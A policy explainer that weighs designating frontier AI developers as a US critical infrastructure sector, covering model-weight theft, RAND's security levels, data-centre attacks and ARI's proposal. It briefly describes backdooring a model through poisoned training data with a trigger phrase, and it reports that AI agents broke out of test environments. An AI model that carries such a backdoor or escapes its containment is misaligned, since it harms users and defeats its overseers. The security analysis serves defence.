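# Designating Frontier AI as a Critical Infrastructure Sector

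## What critical infrastructure status is and where frontier AI stands now

Governments use the term "critical infrastructure" for systems a country cannot easily do without, such as its power grid, water supply, banks and telephone networks. Unlike other industries, these have a government agency that leads on their security, receive official warnings about threats, and in some cases must follow security rules or report attacks. There is now a question of whether to give the same status to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

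*Critical Infrastructure* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) traces the idea, which is older than the term, to the years between the world wars, when American and British military theorists speculated that bombing an enemy's industry might win a war cheaply. Allied planners then looked for the few plants and systems whose loss would cripple the Axis economy, and had persistent trouble finding them. In the 1990s American officials began asking which systems were that vital to their own country. In 1998 President Clinton directed federal agencies to work with private companies on protecting the systems essential to the minimum operations of the economy and the government.

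### The definition and the sectors

Congress wrote the current US definition of critical infrastructure shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The definition, in 42 U.S.C. § 5195c(e), covers physical and "virtual" systems and assets on which the country depends so heavily that their "incapacity or destruction" would be "debilitating" for its security, its economy, or public health or safety.

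Because the definition includes "virtual" assets, software and data can qualify as well as dams. The test is what would happen to the country if the asset stopped working, not how much it is worth to its owner or how likely an attack is. "Debilitating" is a high bar with no numerical threshold, so officials have to judge what meets it, and they have not always judged well. When the Department of Homeland Security asked the states to nominate assets for a national database, the list grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks on it. Auburn (2025), a university issue brief, argues that thirty years of broadening the term have made it a poor tool for setting priorities, which bears on any plan to add another industry.

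Presidential directives have divided US critical infrastructure into 16 sectors: energy; water and wastewater; dams; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; chemicals; critical manufacturing; the defence industrial base; information technology; communications; transportation systems; financial services; health care and public health; emergency services; food and agriculture; government facilities; and commercial facilities. President Biden restated the list in April 2024 in National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). A federal agency, called the sector risk management agency, leads the government's work with each sector, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the overall effort. President Trump ordered a review of NSM-22 in March 2025. The sector agencies still had a part in the strategy that CISA published in October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA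 Issues 2030 Strategy to Bolster National Cyber Defense* (2026).

Private companies own much of this infrastructure. They protect it against losses they would bear themselves, but the damage from a failure can spread much further. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a small natural gas station in rural Michigan put the region's gas supply at risk. The utility paid for its equipment and lost business, but the governor also had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats, and carmakers stopped production.

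The federal government has usually addressed this gap through partnership with companies, and has kept regulation for particular industries. Owners remain responsible for their own security. Each sector has an industry council and a government council, through which owners confer with officials. Many owners also belong to an information sharing and analysis centre, where companies pool warnings about threats. Taking part is voluntary. In return, the government offers companies information about threats, analysis of national risks that few firms could do themselves, and a chance to talk to officials who are not there as regulators. Confidentiality matters in these talks because companies dislike describing their weaknesses in public. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security abolished the framework that had protected that confidentiality. A successor, ANCHOR-CI, has been in place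 since July 2026.

### Four things the status can mean

People who call for an industry to become critical infrastructure may mean any of four things: a label for the industry, a place on a list of priority companies, services, or legal duties. In the United States, getting one of these does not necessarily bring the others.

Critical infrastructure status means belonging to one of the 16 sectors. It applies to a kind of business, and for most purposes the companies in that business identify themselves as members. In *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, describes the status as official recognition that an industry is part of a function on which the population and the economy depend. This recognition can influence how agencies spend limited resources, but it doesn't guarantee that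 much will happen. The food and agriculture industry, for example, set up an information sharing centre in 2002 and closed it in 2008 because too few companies used it. A replacement under that name appeared only in 2023.

Federal priority lists are far narrower than sectors and leave out most of the companies in them. In 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to keep a classified list of assets whose loss would have catastrophic national or regional effects. In May 2021 that list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier. NSM-22 added a list of organisations, called systemically important entities, that control infrastructure whose disruption could cause nationally significant, cascading harm. Under the memorandum, federal agencies use this second list to guide where they direct their help and what risk management they expect.

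The services come mainly from CISA, which has offered owners and operators vulnerability scanning, intrusion monitoring, threat reports and visits from security advisers, all at no charge. The benefits Johnson expects designation to bring AI companies are largely services like these, along with help responding to incidents. Companies may decline them, and how much CISA can provide depends on its staff and budget.

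Legal duties come instead from statutes and from the regulators that Congress has empowered, industry by industry. Nuclear plants operate under extensive safety and reporting rules because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the power to impose them, and many of those rules go back to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Pipelines belong to the transportation sector, but for years the Transportation Security Administration did not use its legal authority to regulate them because it preferred voluntary standards. It ordered operators to report incidents and name a cybersecurity coordinator only after the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week.

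A sector can also keep its critical infrastructure status after its legal duties lapse. CISA enforced anti-terrorism standards at chemical plants until July 2023, when its legal authority to do so expired, although the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it. CISA could then only encourage the plants to keep up their security measures, but chemicals remained one of the 16 sectors.

In American law, the critical infrastructure label does not by itself impose duties, but it can help determine who has them when another law refers to it. The main example is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). The rule that CISA proposed under it in 2024 would require companies in the 16 sectors to report serious cyber incidents if they exceeded a certain size or met criteria specific to their sector. Each company would have to determine its own sector, a task that *Scope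 Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* (Brown, Brown and White, 2026) described as a challenge. At the time, the final rule was due in the autumn of 2026.

In March 2020, during the pandemic, CISA published guidelines on which workers counted as critical infrastructure workers. The guidelines were only advisory, but some states wrote them into their rules on workplace closures, which gave them legal force there. Designating AI as critical infrastructure could likewise have consequences that its sponsors never wrote into the designation.

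The United Kingdom's critical national infrastructure (CNI) is essentially a list of national assets that ministers and officials draw up according to the harm their loss would cause. The European Union instead lists types of entity in legislation, and an organisation that fits a listed type and meets the size rules generally takes on cybersecurity duties as a direct result.

### Where AI stands in the American scheme

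AI has no sector of its own. Johnson counted the same 16 sectors in August 2026, when he reported on a proposal by the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation to designate the AI industry as critical infrastructure. A later SC Media commentary, *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, also assumes that AI has not been designated.

No designation of frontier AI as a critical infrastructure sector was known as of early December 2026, but the federal government had taken other steps on AI. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance on the tech*). On 29 September, he signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to use the term "super intelligence"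 instead of "artificial intelligence". The order puts no obligations on private parties, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026, *What's In A Name?*). Also on 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits.

CISA's October strategy includes work to secure "superintelligence", which *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical infrastructure* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists with quantum computing as a new technology. This work addresses a technology and does not create a critical infrastructure sector.

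On 2 December CISA, the National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on what the latest models can do in cryptography. *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (The Paypers, 2026), which summarises the statement, lists AI developers among the companies that the administration is bringing together and critical infrastructure providers as a further group. This is weak evidence that the developers had not been designated as critical infrastructure. Officials who had just designated them would probably have put it differently, but the statement was about encryption, not sector membership. Two days later *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) reported on a White House meeting with the companies about carrying out the September accord. The companies undertook to have internal teams and outside auditors by the end of the year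 and wanted the independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, none of which depends on critical infrastructure status.

Although there is no AI sector, frontier AI developers probably fit the description of the information technology sector, which the Congressional Research Service says includes hardware manufacturers, software developers and service providers. A company that trains a model and sells access to it over the internet is, on any ordinary reading, both a software developer and a service provider. Since owners and operators identify themselves as members, it could take part without waiting for a ruling. However, the government has not singled out these developers within the sector, and Hayden seemed to regard the matter as unsettled. He told Johnson that he expected frontier models to come under the status one day, through a new sector or an existing one such as information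 technology.

### What a frontier AI developer has to protect

A developer's most distinctive possession is its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training a model takes a great deal of computing and expertise, but the weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies them can run the model on suitable hardware. Developers also have training methods, which consist of code, data preparation, and knowledge of which experiments worked and which failed. Some of this is documented, but some is known only to staff.

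Computing clusters are large groups of specialised chips in data centres, on which developers train models and run them for customers. A company other than the developer may own the building and the machines. The running service is the software and network connections through which customers send requests and get answers. The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation covers all of this and more, including chips and the systems that developers use to evaluate their models.

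Security specialists divide the protection of such things into three properties. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can read or copy something. An intruder who downloads a developer's weights breaches it, even if the service keeps running normally. *Integrity* means that nobody has altered something without permission. A saboteur would breach it by tampering with training data so that the finished model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. *Availability* means that authorised users can use something when they need it. An attack on a data centre breaches it by cutting customers off from a model. Johnson noted that Iranian drones had struck Amazon data centres.

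The statutory definition covers these properties unevenly. "Incapacity or destruction" describes a loss of availability almost exactly. CISA, founded in 2018, later drew up a companion list of national critical functions that covers integrity more clearly, because its test includes "corruption" as well as disruption. Theft of weights fits neither wording well, because the developer still has its model and the service still works.

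## Protection against outages and protection against theft of model weights

Governments have built most of their critical infrastructure programmes around events like service outages. For a frontier AI developer, the theft of its best model's weights may do more lasting damage than a three-day outage, even if the intruder copies them without interrupting service. Some of the usual remedies for an outage would also make such a theft easier.

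### An outage and a theft compared

Customers notice an outage within minutes because their requests fail. They also bear most of the early harm, as work that relies on the service stops or moves to a slower alternative. The company loses revenue until the service returns, so it shares its customers' interest in ending the outage. After a three-day outage, most customers resume their work where it stopped.

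On 1 March 2026, during the war with Iran, drone strikes damaged three data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other businesses. Customers' systems slowed or returned errors, and AWS at first blamed a local power fault, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. AWS splits each region into separate zones so that the region can survive the loss of one, but the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* names three large banks, two payment firms and a ride-hailing platform among the businesses that reported disruption. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there.

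AWS told customers to restore their data from backups in other regions and redirect their traffic, but some data had no such backup. In September AWS still could not restore its Bahrain facility and one zone in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that customers had lost data permanently. So an outage can be irreversible too, at least for anything stored in only one place.

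Redundancy, backups and restoration plans are still the right tools, provided the copies are far enough apart. They would also suit a frontier developer, since its models run in data centers too. Fox LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry's vulnerability* points out that fences and guards keep out intruders, not missiles. None of the services CISA has offered to owners would stop a drone.

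AI data centres can be sabotaged in peacetime. In April 2025 TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to China* described a study by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. Gladstone said it had learned of an attack on one component that would have taken a large AI data centre offline for months if it had succeeded. It also claimed that an attack costing as little as $20,000 could disable a $2 billion site for six months to a year. Gladstone redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

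A theft of weights, by contrast, gives customers no reason to complain. The thief gets the result of the training without paying most of its cost. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that generating a thousand tokens (about 750 words) with a finished model cost less than half a cent. The thief can also run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

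A developer whose model weights are stolen loses part of its lead over rivals, but people with no connection to the developer may lose more. In *The Invisible Backbone*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the non-profit that proposed designating AI, cites Anthropic's claim that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities. A hostile intelligence service with a copy of such a model could search the software of hospitals and utilities for flaws they had not yet patched. The theft might then lead to the kind of failure that the statutory definition describes, but at a hospital or utility rather than at the developer.

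Theft of model weights may go unnoticed for a long time. Federal prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with uploading more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI infrastructure to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023, according to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, nineteen months after the alleged copying began. Ding pleaded not guilty, and the files held trade secrets about chips and software, not weights. Professional spies probably stay undetected for longer. RAND found that most intrusions by advanced, often state-backed groups last for years before discovery, and many national security experts told its researchers that the public never learns of the vast majority of top-level state operations.

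A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights. It can close the route the thief used, but the stolen copy still works, although it loses value as better models appear. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Those leaks became known because the models spread publicly, whereas a foreign intelligence service would have no reason to publish its copy.

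Backups do not help when model weights are stolen, because the developer still has its own copy. They can even make theft easier, since one of the methods RAND lists is finding an extra, less secure copy. RAND advises developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, whereas an engineer worried about outages would want more copies in more places.

### RAND's five security levels

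RAND's researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources and listed 38 routes to the weights, grouped into nine categories. The routes include software flaws, stolen credentials, weak or badly configured access controls, AI-specific techniques, eavesdropping, physical entry, suppliers and insiders. The experts helped rate how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. Each security level consists of the measures a developer needs to stop one class of attacker, including all the measures of the levels below it.

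| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and anyone attacking at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, sign-off by several people |
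| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers of defence |

The hardware limits at level 4 rely on the size of the files. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, a thief with a connection of 100 megabytes a second can remove them in under three hours. At one megabyte a second, the same theft takes nearly twelve days, which gives the security team much more time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it would be very helpful without disrupting ordinary use much, while others called it ineffective and said it would badly hamper legitimate work. They also disagreed about the upper levels in general. A few thought level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while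 others thought no system could ever seriously hinder the most capable states.

A strong defence against one way of copying a model does not make up for a weak defence against another. Distillation, for example, requires no break-in. A developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, and so wants the better model's service to stay up. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

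In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers from AI companies and government security specialists, has since begun to work out what level 5 would require. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each in a single building, inside a network with no outside connection. Only approved and signed code could run there, and there would be a physical limit on the data leaving. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one model across several sites.

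The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to. That means starting work on buildings and chips now, because both take years. The task force lists as an open question whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough without government involvement.

A spy might want the methods and know-how behind a model as well as its weights. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), applies the five levels to these methods and know-how and identifies 44 ways to obtain them. Know-how is harder to protect than weights because it sits in code, messages and people's heads, and an employee can give some of it away in a short conversation.

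### Where the developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither was fully at level 3. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as calling that level "well below what you need" against a state such as China.

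The report alone would be weak evidence, but Anthropic has conceded much of it. In August it acknowledged that its defences were insufficient against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques and against sophisticated insiders. It added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). OpenAI responded that it has many layers of protection and uses AI in them, according to Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*.

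*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary by attacksurfaceai, also puts frontier companies at roughly level 3. It describes a reported incident in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through access that Anthropic had given a contractor. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but RAND lists suppliers with privileged access among the routes to stealing weights.

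Rosen said that better protection would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and giving fewer employees access to the weights, all of which could slow the development of new models. A company that did this alone would risk falling behind its competitors, while much of the benefit would go to people who are not its customers. Utilities have a similar problem, because their own losses from an outage are smaller than everyone else's. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the government should require the companies to do much more.

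### How far other sectors depend on a few models

The case for treating frontier AI as infrastructure rests largely on the claim that outages will matter more than they used to. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI in turn needs power, water and telecommunications, so a failure on either side could spread to the other. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in when something goes wrong. Utilities have struggled with cyber threats since they began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s, and the paper warns that the same could happen with AI, with higher stakes.

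ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week, and a 2025 survey in which 51 per cent of professional software developers said they used AI tools every day. The US military has used AI tools for targeting in Iran.

Heavy use alone does not establish the dependence that the definition requires. A programmer who loses an AI assistant for three days can write code by hand or switch to a competing product. "AI" also covers much more than frontier models. ARI notes that banks have used AI to detect fraud for over a decade, and that researchers and companies have long applied machine learning to grid data. Much of that would keep running if every frontier developer went offline. Better evidence would show how many hospitals or power companies run an essential process on one developer's model with no second supplier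 and no staff ready to take over. ARI counts users instead. Dependence is probably growing, as Pendleton and colleagues say, but a three-day outage at one frontier developer might still not be "debilitating".

If other sectors do come to depend more on frontier models, the models they rely on will be the hardest to protect from theft, because developers must serve them to outside customers. The isolated network in the task force's draft is meant only for training and the developer's own use of its models, and RAND said that developers would need more research before they could run public services at level 5.

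### Tampered models

Tampering with a model resembles theft at first, because nobody notices it, and an outage later. Suppose a saboteur poisons a model's training data so that a trigger phrase makes the model write insecure code. The developer finds nothing in testing because no test contains the phrase, so it releases the model, and customers build products on it. ARI warns that a flaw in one such model can spread to the software built on it, and cites a claim by Microsoft's chief executive that AI writes about 30 per cent of the company's code. When someone discovers the tampering, the developer has to withdraw the model, and every customer loses it at once.

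Backups help if the developer has a version from before the tampering and can identify it. If the training data was poisoned, the model may have no clean version, and the developer may have to retrain it. Restoring a backup or retraining doesn't fix the insecure code that customers have already put into their products. A second supplier offers some protection, but developers often collect training data from the same public sources, so both could use the same poisoned data.

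Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available defences against malicious data do not stop sophisticated attackers. In their draft, they call for developers to quarantine outside data until it has passed automated checks and human review, and to pay for research into better detection. RAND left integrity and availability out of its 2024 study, so a developer's place on the five levels measures its resistance to theft and does not show whether someone has altered its models. The statutory definition fits tampering better than theft, since a model that nobody can safely use is incapacitated in any ordinary sense. But the definition fits only once the tampering is discovered, and much of the harm may have happened by then.

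### Where infrastructure programmes already guard secrets

The words "incapacity or destruction" are part of the test for which systems are critical. They do not limit the help that follows to preventing outages, so a developer that qualified because its failure would hurt the country could still ask for help against thieves. There are precedents for protecting critical sectors against theft. The defence industrial base sector is full of companies whose secrets foreign states want, and RAND's level 3 draws on the cybersecurity standards that the Pentagon sets for them. Security rules for chemical and nuclear sites have covered theft of dangerous material as well as sabotage. Each of RAND's first four levels also refers to a stage of CISA's guidance on "zero trust", the practice of checking every user and device instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.

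Such help may not achieve much against a foreign state. RAND cited a US intelligence assessment that several foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of American infrastructure, and concluded that the rules and resources available to those sectors do not reliably protect them. Rosen wants the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialised security expertise, which goes well beyond scanning for vulnerabilities.

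Designation could also make model weights easier to steal. Officials who designate developers because outages would be harmful will tend to ask for spare capacity, distant backup sites and fast restoration, and every extra site that runs the model holds another copy of the weights. Whoever wrote the rules would have to decide whether preventing outages or preventing theft takes priority when the two conflict. At level 5, RAND puts preventing theft first and would have developers leave a critical fault unrepaired rather than connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix it.

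## How the United States adds a sector, and the proposals for AI

Congress set out the formal procedure for adding a sector in section 9002 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021. It told the Secretary of Homeland Security to review the existing sectors, recommend any changes, and repeat the evaluation at least every five years. The President then has 180 days to act on a recommendation and must tell Congress why he accepted or rejected it. Presidents have named sectors and their lead agencies in directives or memoranda, most recently in NSM-22.

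Congress also wanted a method for choosing sectors, and CISA proposed one in November 2021. According to ARI's summary, the method has four tests. A sector's assets and systems must share a function that serves the public, the state or the economy. Disrupting the sector must have debilitating effects on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Existing rules, policies and governance must be inadequate for managing risks across the sector. Finally, the sector must stand to gain from the coordination that designation brings. CISA offered these tests to aid decisions, and they do not bind the President.

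The five-year period after CISA's report ended in November 2026, but no official recommendation for an AI sector is known. A president could probably add an AI sector without a recommendation, since presidents were naming sectors by directive long before 2021.

### Whether NSM-22 is still in force

NSM-22 still appears to be in force, although the evidence is indirect. A presidential memorandum normally stands until a president withdraws or replaces it, and ordering a review does neither. In March 2025 Trump issued Executive Order 14239, which directed his national security adviser to develop new policy documents on infrastructure. A year later those documents were still unavailable, according to the Congressional Research Service. In August 2026 ARI still treated NSM-22 as the current framework, and CISA's October strategy kept a role for the sector agencies.

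Trump could still replace NSM-22. *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a White House release dated 26 November, announces a coordinated effort that includes modernising federal systems. If he did replace NSM-22, he could change the sectors and their lead agencies with only his signature. The review procedure would remain in force, because only Congress can repeal section 9002.

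### Space systems and the bioeconomy

Two other industries, space systems and the bioeconomy, came close to becoming sectors in 2024. Space systems include satellites and the ground stations that control them, and the bioeconomy consists of the industries built on biotechnology and biological resources. CISA had proposed evaluating both under its four tests.

In 2023, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a congressional commission on cyber strategy, argued that space should be designated a critical infrastructure sector. It said that adversaries had already attacked and spied on space systems, that other sectors depended on those systems, that their technology was unusual, and that much of the American ground equipment was abroad. It acknowledged that the Pentagon and the Federal Communications Commission already had authority over parts of the industry.

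President Biden left space and the bioeconomy out of NSM-22. According to ARI, senior officials said that space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors" that a separate one did not make sense, and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough to justify a new sector.

An industry can get some of the benefits of a critical infrastructure sector without becoming one. The space industry, for example, has set up its own information sharing centre, which opened a watch centre in Colorado Springs in 2023 to monitor threats to space systems. Visner (2026), testifying for the information sharing centre before a House subcommittee, said it had also announced hubs in Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom.

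### ARI's proposal

ARI wants the President to create an AI sector by national security memorandum. Its sector would cover organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose primary purpose is to develop, train, deploy and operate AI systems. It divides them into four parts:

- model development and software, including model weights and the systems that developers use to evaluate models;
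- computing infrastructure, such as data centres and the hardware in them;
- the design and manufacture of specialised chips, with their supply chain;
- the platforms that deliver models to customers.

Energy, communications and information technology would remain separate sectors, but equipment built specifically for AI computing would move into the new sector. ARI counts the communications links between AI data centres as such equipment, along with some power transmission and on-site generation.

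The memorandum would give the sector a lead agency, which would work with companies on security standards and identify AI developers or suppliers as systemically important entities. The memorandum would also add AI to the national risk management plan that goes to the President every two years. Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share their findings with companies where the law allows. The lead agency's role would extend well beyond security to coordinating financing, faster permits and powers such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial production. Faster permits might matter more than threat reports to a company that wants to build a data centre quickly.

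ARI wants Congress to have CISA set up a task force that would audit the physical, cyber and personnel security of AI data centres and work with companies on enforceable standards. It also wants Congress to fund grants for security technology through DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. If only the President acted, AI would get a lead agency and a place in federal planning, but the audits, standards and grants would have no new law or money to support them.

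The proposal has drawn criticism from the left. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reported that industry groups had spent months pushing for designation, and that designation would lead AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information about US citizens. The claim that the main result would be surveillance of AI's critics comes from unnamed sources, and ARI's recommendations concern threats to AI infrastructure. However, protesters as well as spies can threaten a data centre, and ARI does not specify what information about individuals the companies and law enforcement could exchange.

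### A separate data centre sector

In the spring of 2026 a House homeland security subcommittee heard testimony on making AI data centres a sector. Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee said the current framework did not make clear which agency should understand the risk, coordinate with industry or lead the response to an attack. According to ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with security clearances, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 63 per cent of the American data centre market.

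Security vendors who spoke to ClearanceJobs mostly agreed that data centres were critical, but several doubted that calling them critical would accomplish much. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs complained that Washington tends to call things critical "without building the machinery needed to protect" them. Matt Wyckhouse of Finite State wanted operators to prove what technology was in their buildings and whether it had known flaws. Vendors stand to gain from such requirements, but Krell's complaint fits the food and agriculture sector, which went 15 years without an information sharing centre.

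A data centre sector would help protect against physical damage like that done by Iranian drones to Amazon's sites in the Gulf. It would do less for a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which may keep its model weights in another company's building but has its own staff, code and access controls. Protecting only the building would not block most of the 38 ways to steal model weights that RAND identified.

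### Frontier AI against CISA's four tests

Frontier developers provide a common function. They train general-purpose models and sell access to them, and banks, hospitals and government departments buy much the same product. The broader sector ARI proposes is harder to defend, because chip factories, power lines and research laboratories do quite different jobs and are linked mainly by AI's dependence on them.

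CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, has objected to treating AI as infrastructure. He described AI as "something that is generated and derived from" what critical infrastructure provides, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. But software also depends on other people's electricity and networks, and the government still counts software developers as part of a critical sector. His objection therefore probably doesn't rule out a sector limited to frontier developers.

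It is much less certain that losing frontier AI would be debilitating. Perhaps the best evidence that it would be comes from the military. In 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI system for commanders, a formal acquisition programme, and it plans to integrate Maven across its command and control systems. ARI also stresses that many organisations rely on the same few models and could all fail together. It cites a July 2025 incident in which an attacker inserted malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error.

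That was a near miss, but the attacker had altered a product built on a model, not a frontier model itself. ARI shows that civilian use is widespread, but not that civilian users would be unable to cope with an outage. Boguslaw mentions recent failures of aviation and banking software, reportedly caused by hasty patches for flaws that AI had found. Those failures happened while the AI was working, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if it stopped. Frontier AI may therefore meet the standard for national security before it does for the wider economy. In that case, the developers that supply the military might already fit within the defence industrial base sector.

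Existing arrangements are more extensive than ARI's description of a governance gap suggests. Besides the voluntary model testing that Trump requested in June, CISA planned to work with frontier companies to secure their models, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order*. The Treasury and CISA oversee Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates efforts to scan for and check software flaws and distribute patches, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. In April the White House science office also directed agencies to work with companies against foreign campaigns to distil American models.

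These efforts do not manage the risk adequately. OpenAI and other companies often took weeks or months to disclose incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments, and in some cases disclosed them only after outside researchers had found them. The Standard's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November that the White House task force was still discussing national standards for reporting such incidents. Anthropic has said that its security is not good enough to stop the most capable attackers. Frontier AI passes this test more clearly than the others, though a designation that relied on voluntary cooperation would share a weakness of the arrangements it was meant to improve.

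Coordination would probably help too, but it is harder to show that AI developers need a designated sector to get it. A developer that notices an unusual attack on its weights cannot tell whether its rivals are seeing the same thing, and may not want to ask them. Intelligence agencies may know more about the attacker than any company does. But only a few companies are at the frontier, so officials can invite all of them to one meeting, and did so in September. Andersen was already discussing plans for an AI information sharing centre in February 2026, according to CyberScoop's *ai isac* page. The space industry got its centre without being designated a critical infrastructure sector.

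### Does AI succeed where space and the bioeconomy failed?

ARI says AI meets the conditions that space and the bioeconomy could not, because its threats are distinct and no existing regime matches its risks. The comparison with the bioeconomy is fairly persuasive, since few other industries have to worry that someone will copy their main product by querying it thousands of times, or plant a hidden fault in it through public data.

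The comparison with space is much weaker. ARI attributes the decision on space mainly to existing regulation and agencies, but the officials it cites objected that space was already part of many other sectors. ARI says almost the same about AI, describing its use in banking, energy, government and defence, but treats this as evidence that AI deserves its own sector. An official who found that argument unconvincing for space would have little reason to accept it for AI.

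Unlike space, AI also faces the objection that frontier developers already seem to fit the Information Technology sector. ARI lists information technology among the outside sectors that AI depends on, but does not explain why a company that trains and sells models falls outside it. ARI presents incident reporting as a result of creating an AI sector, but if developers already belong to Information Technology, a large one could have to report under CISA's proposed CIRCIA rule without any new designation.

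The Information Technology sector includes a great many companies with ordinary software problems, and membership does not give a frontier developer a specialist to call about stolen model weights. That is a good argument for AI-specific arrangements, which could exist inside the sector. Hayden, the former homeland security official, told Johnson that he expected a bureaucratic fight over who would lead on AI security.

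### What the administration has said

Andersen's remarks on AI are the administration's most direct answer to calls for designation, though he made them before ARI published its proposal. He said data centres and communications networks were "probably critical" but did not say the same of AI itself. He also said CISA was moving away from classifying whole industries and towards protecting the "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most harm.

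His other statements also suggest that CISA is unlikely to recommend a seventeenth sector. In March he said that agencies should not stick rigidly to the official list of who leads each sector (CyberScoop, *CISA official advises agencies not to get too hung up*). On 16 September he said CISA wanted to hire infrastructure experts with broad knowledge instead of specialists in one sector, partly because its resources were limited (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*).

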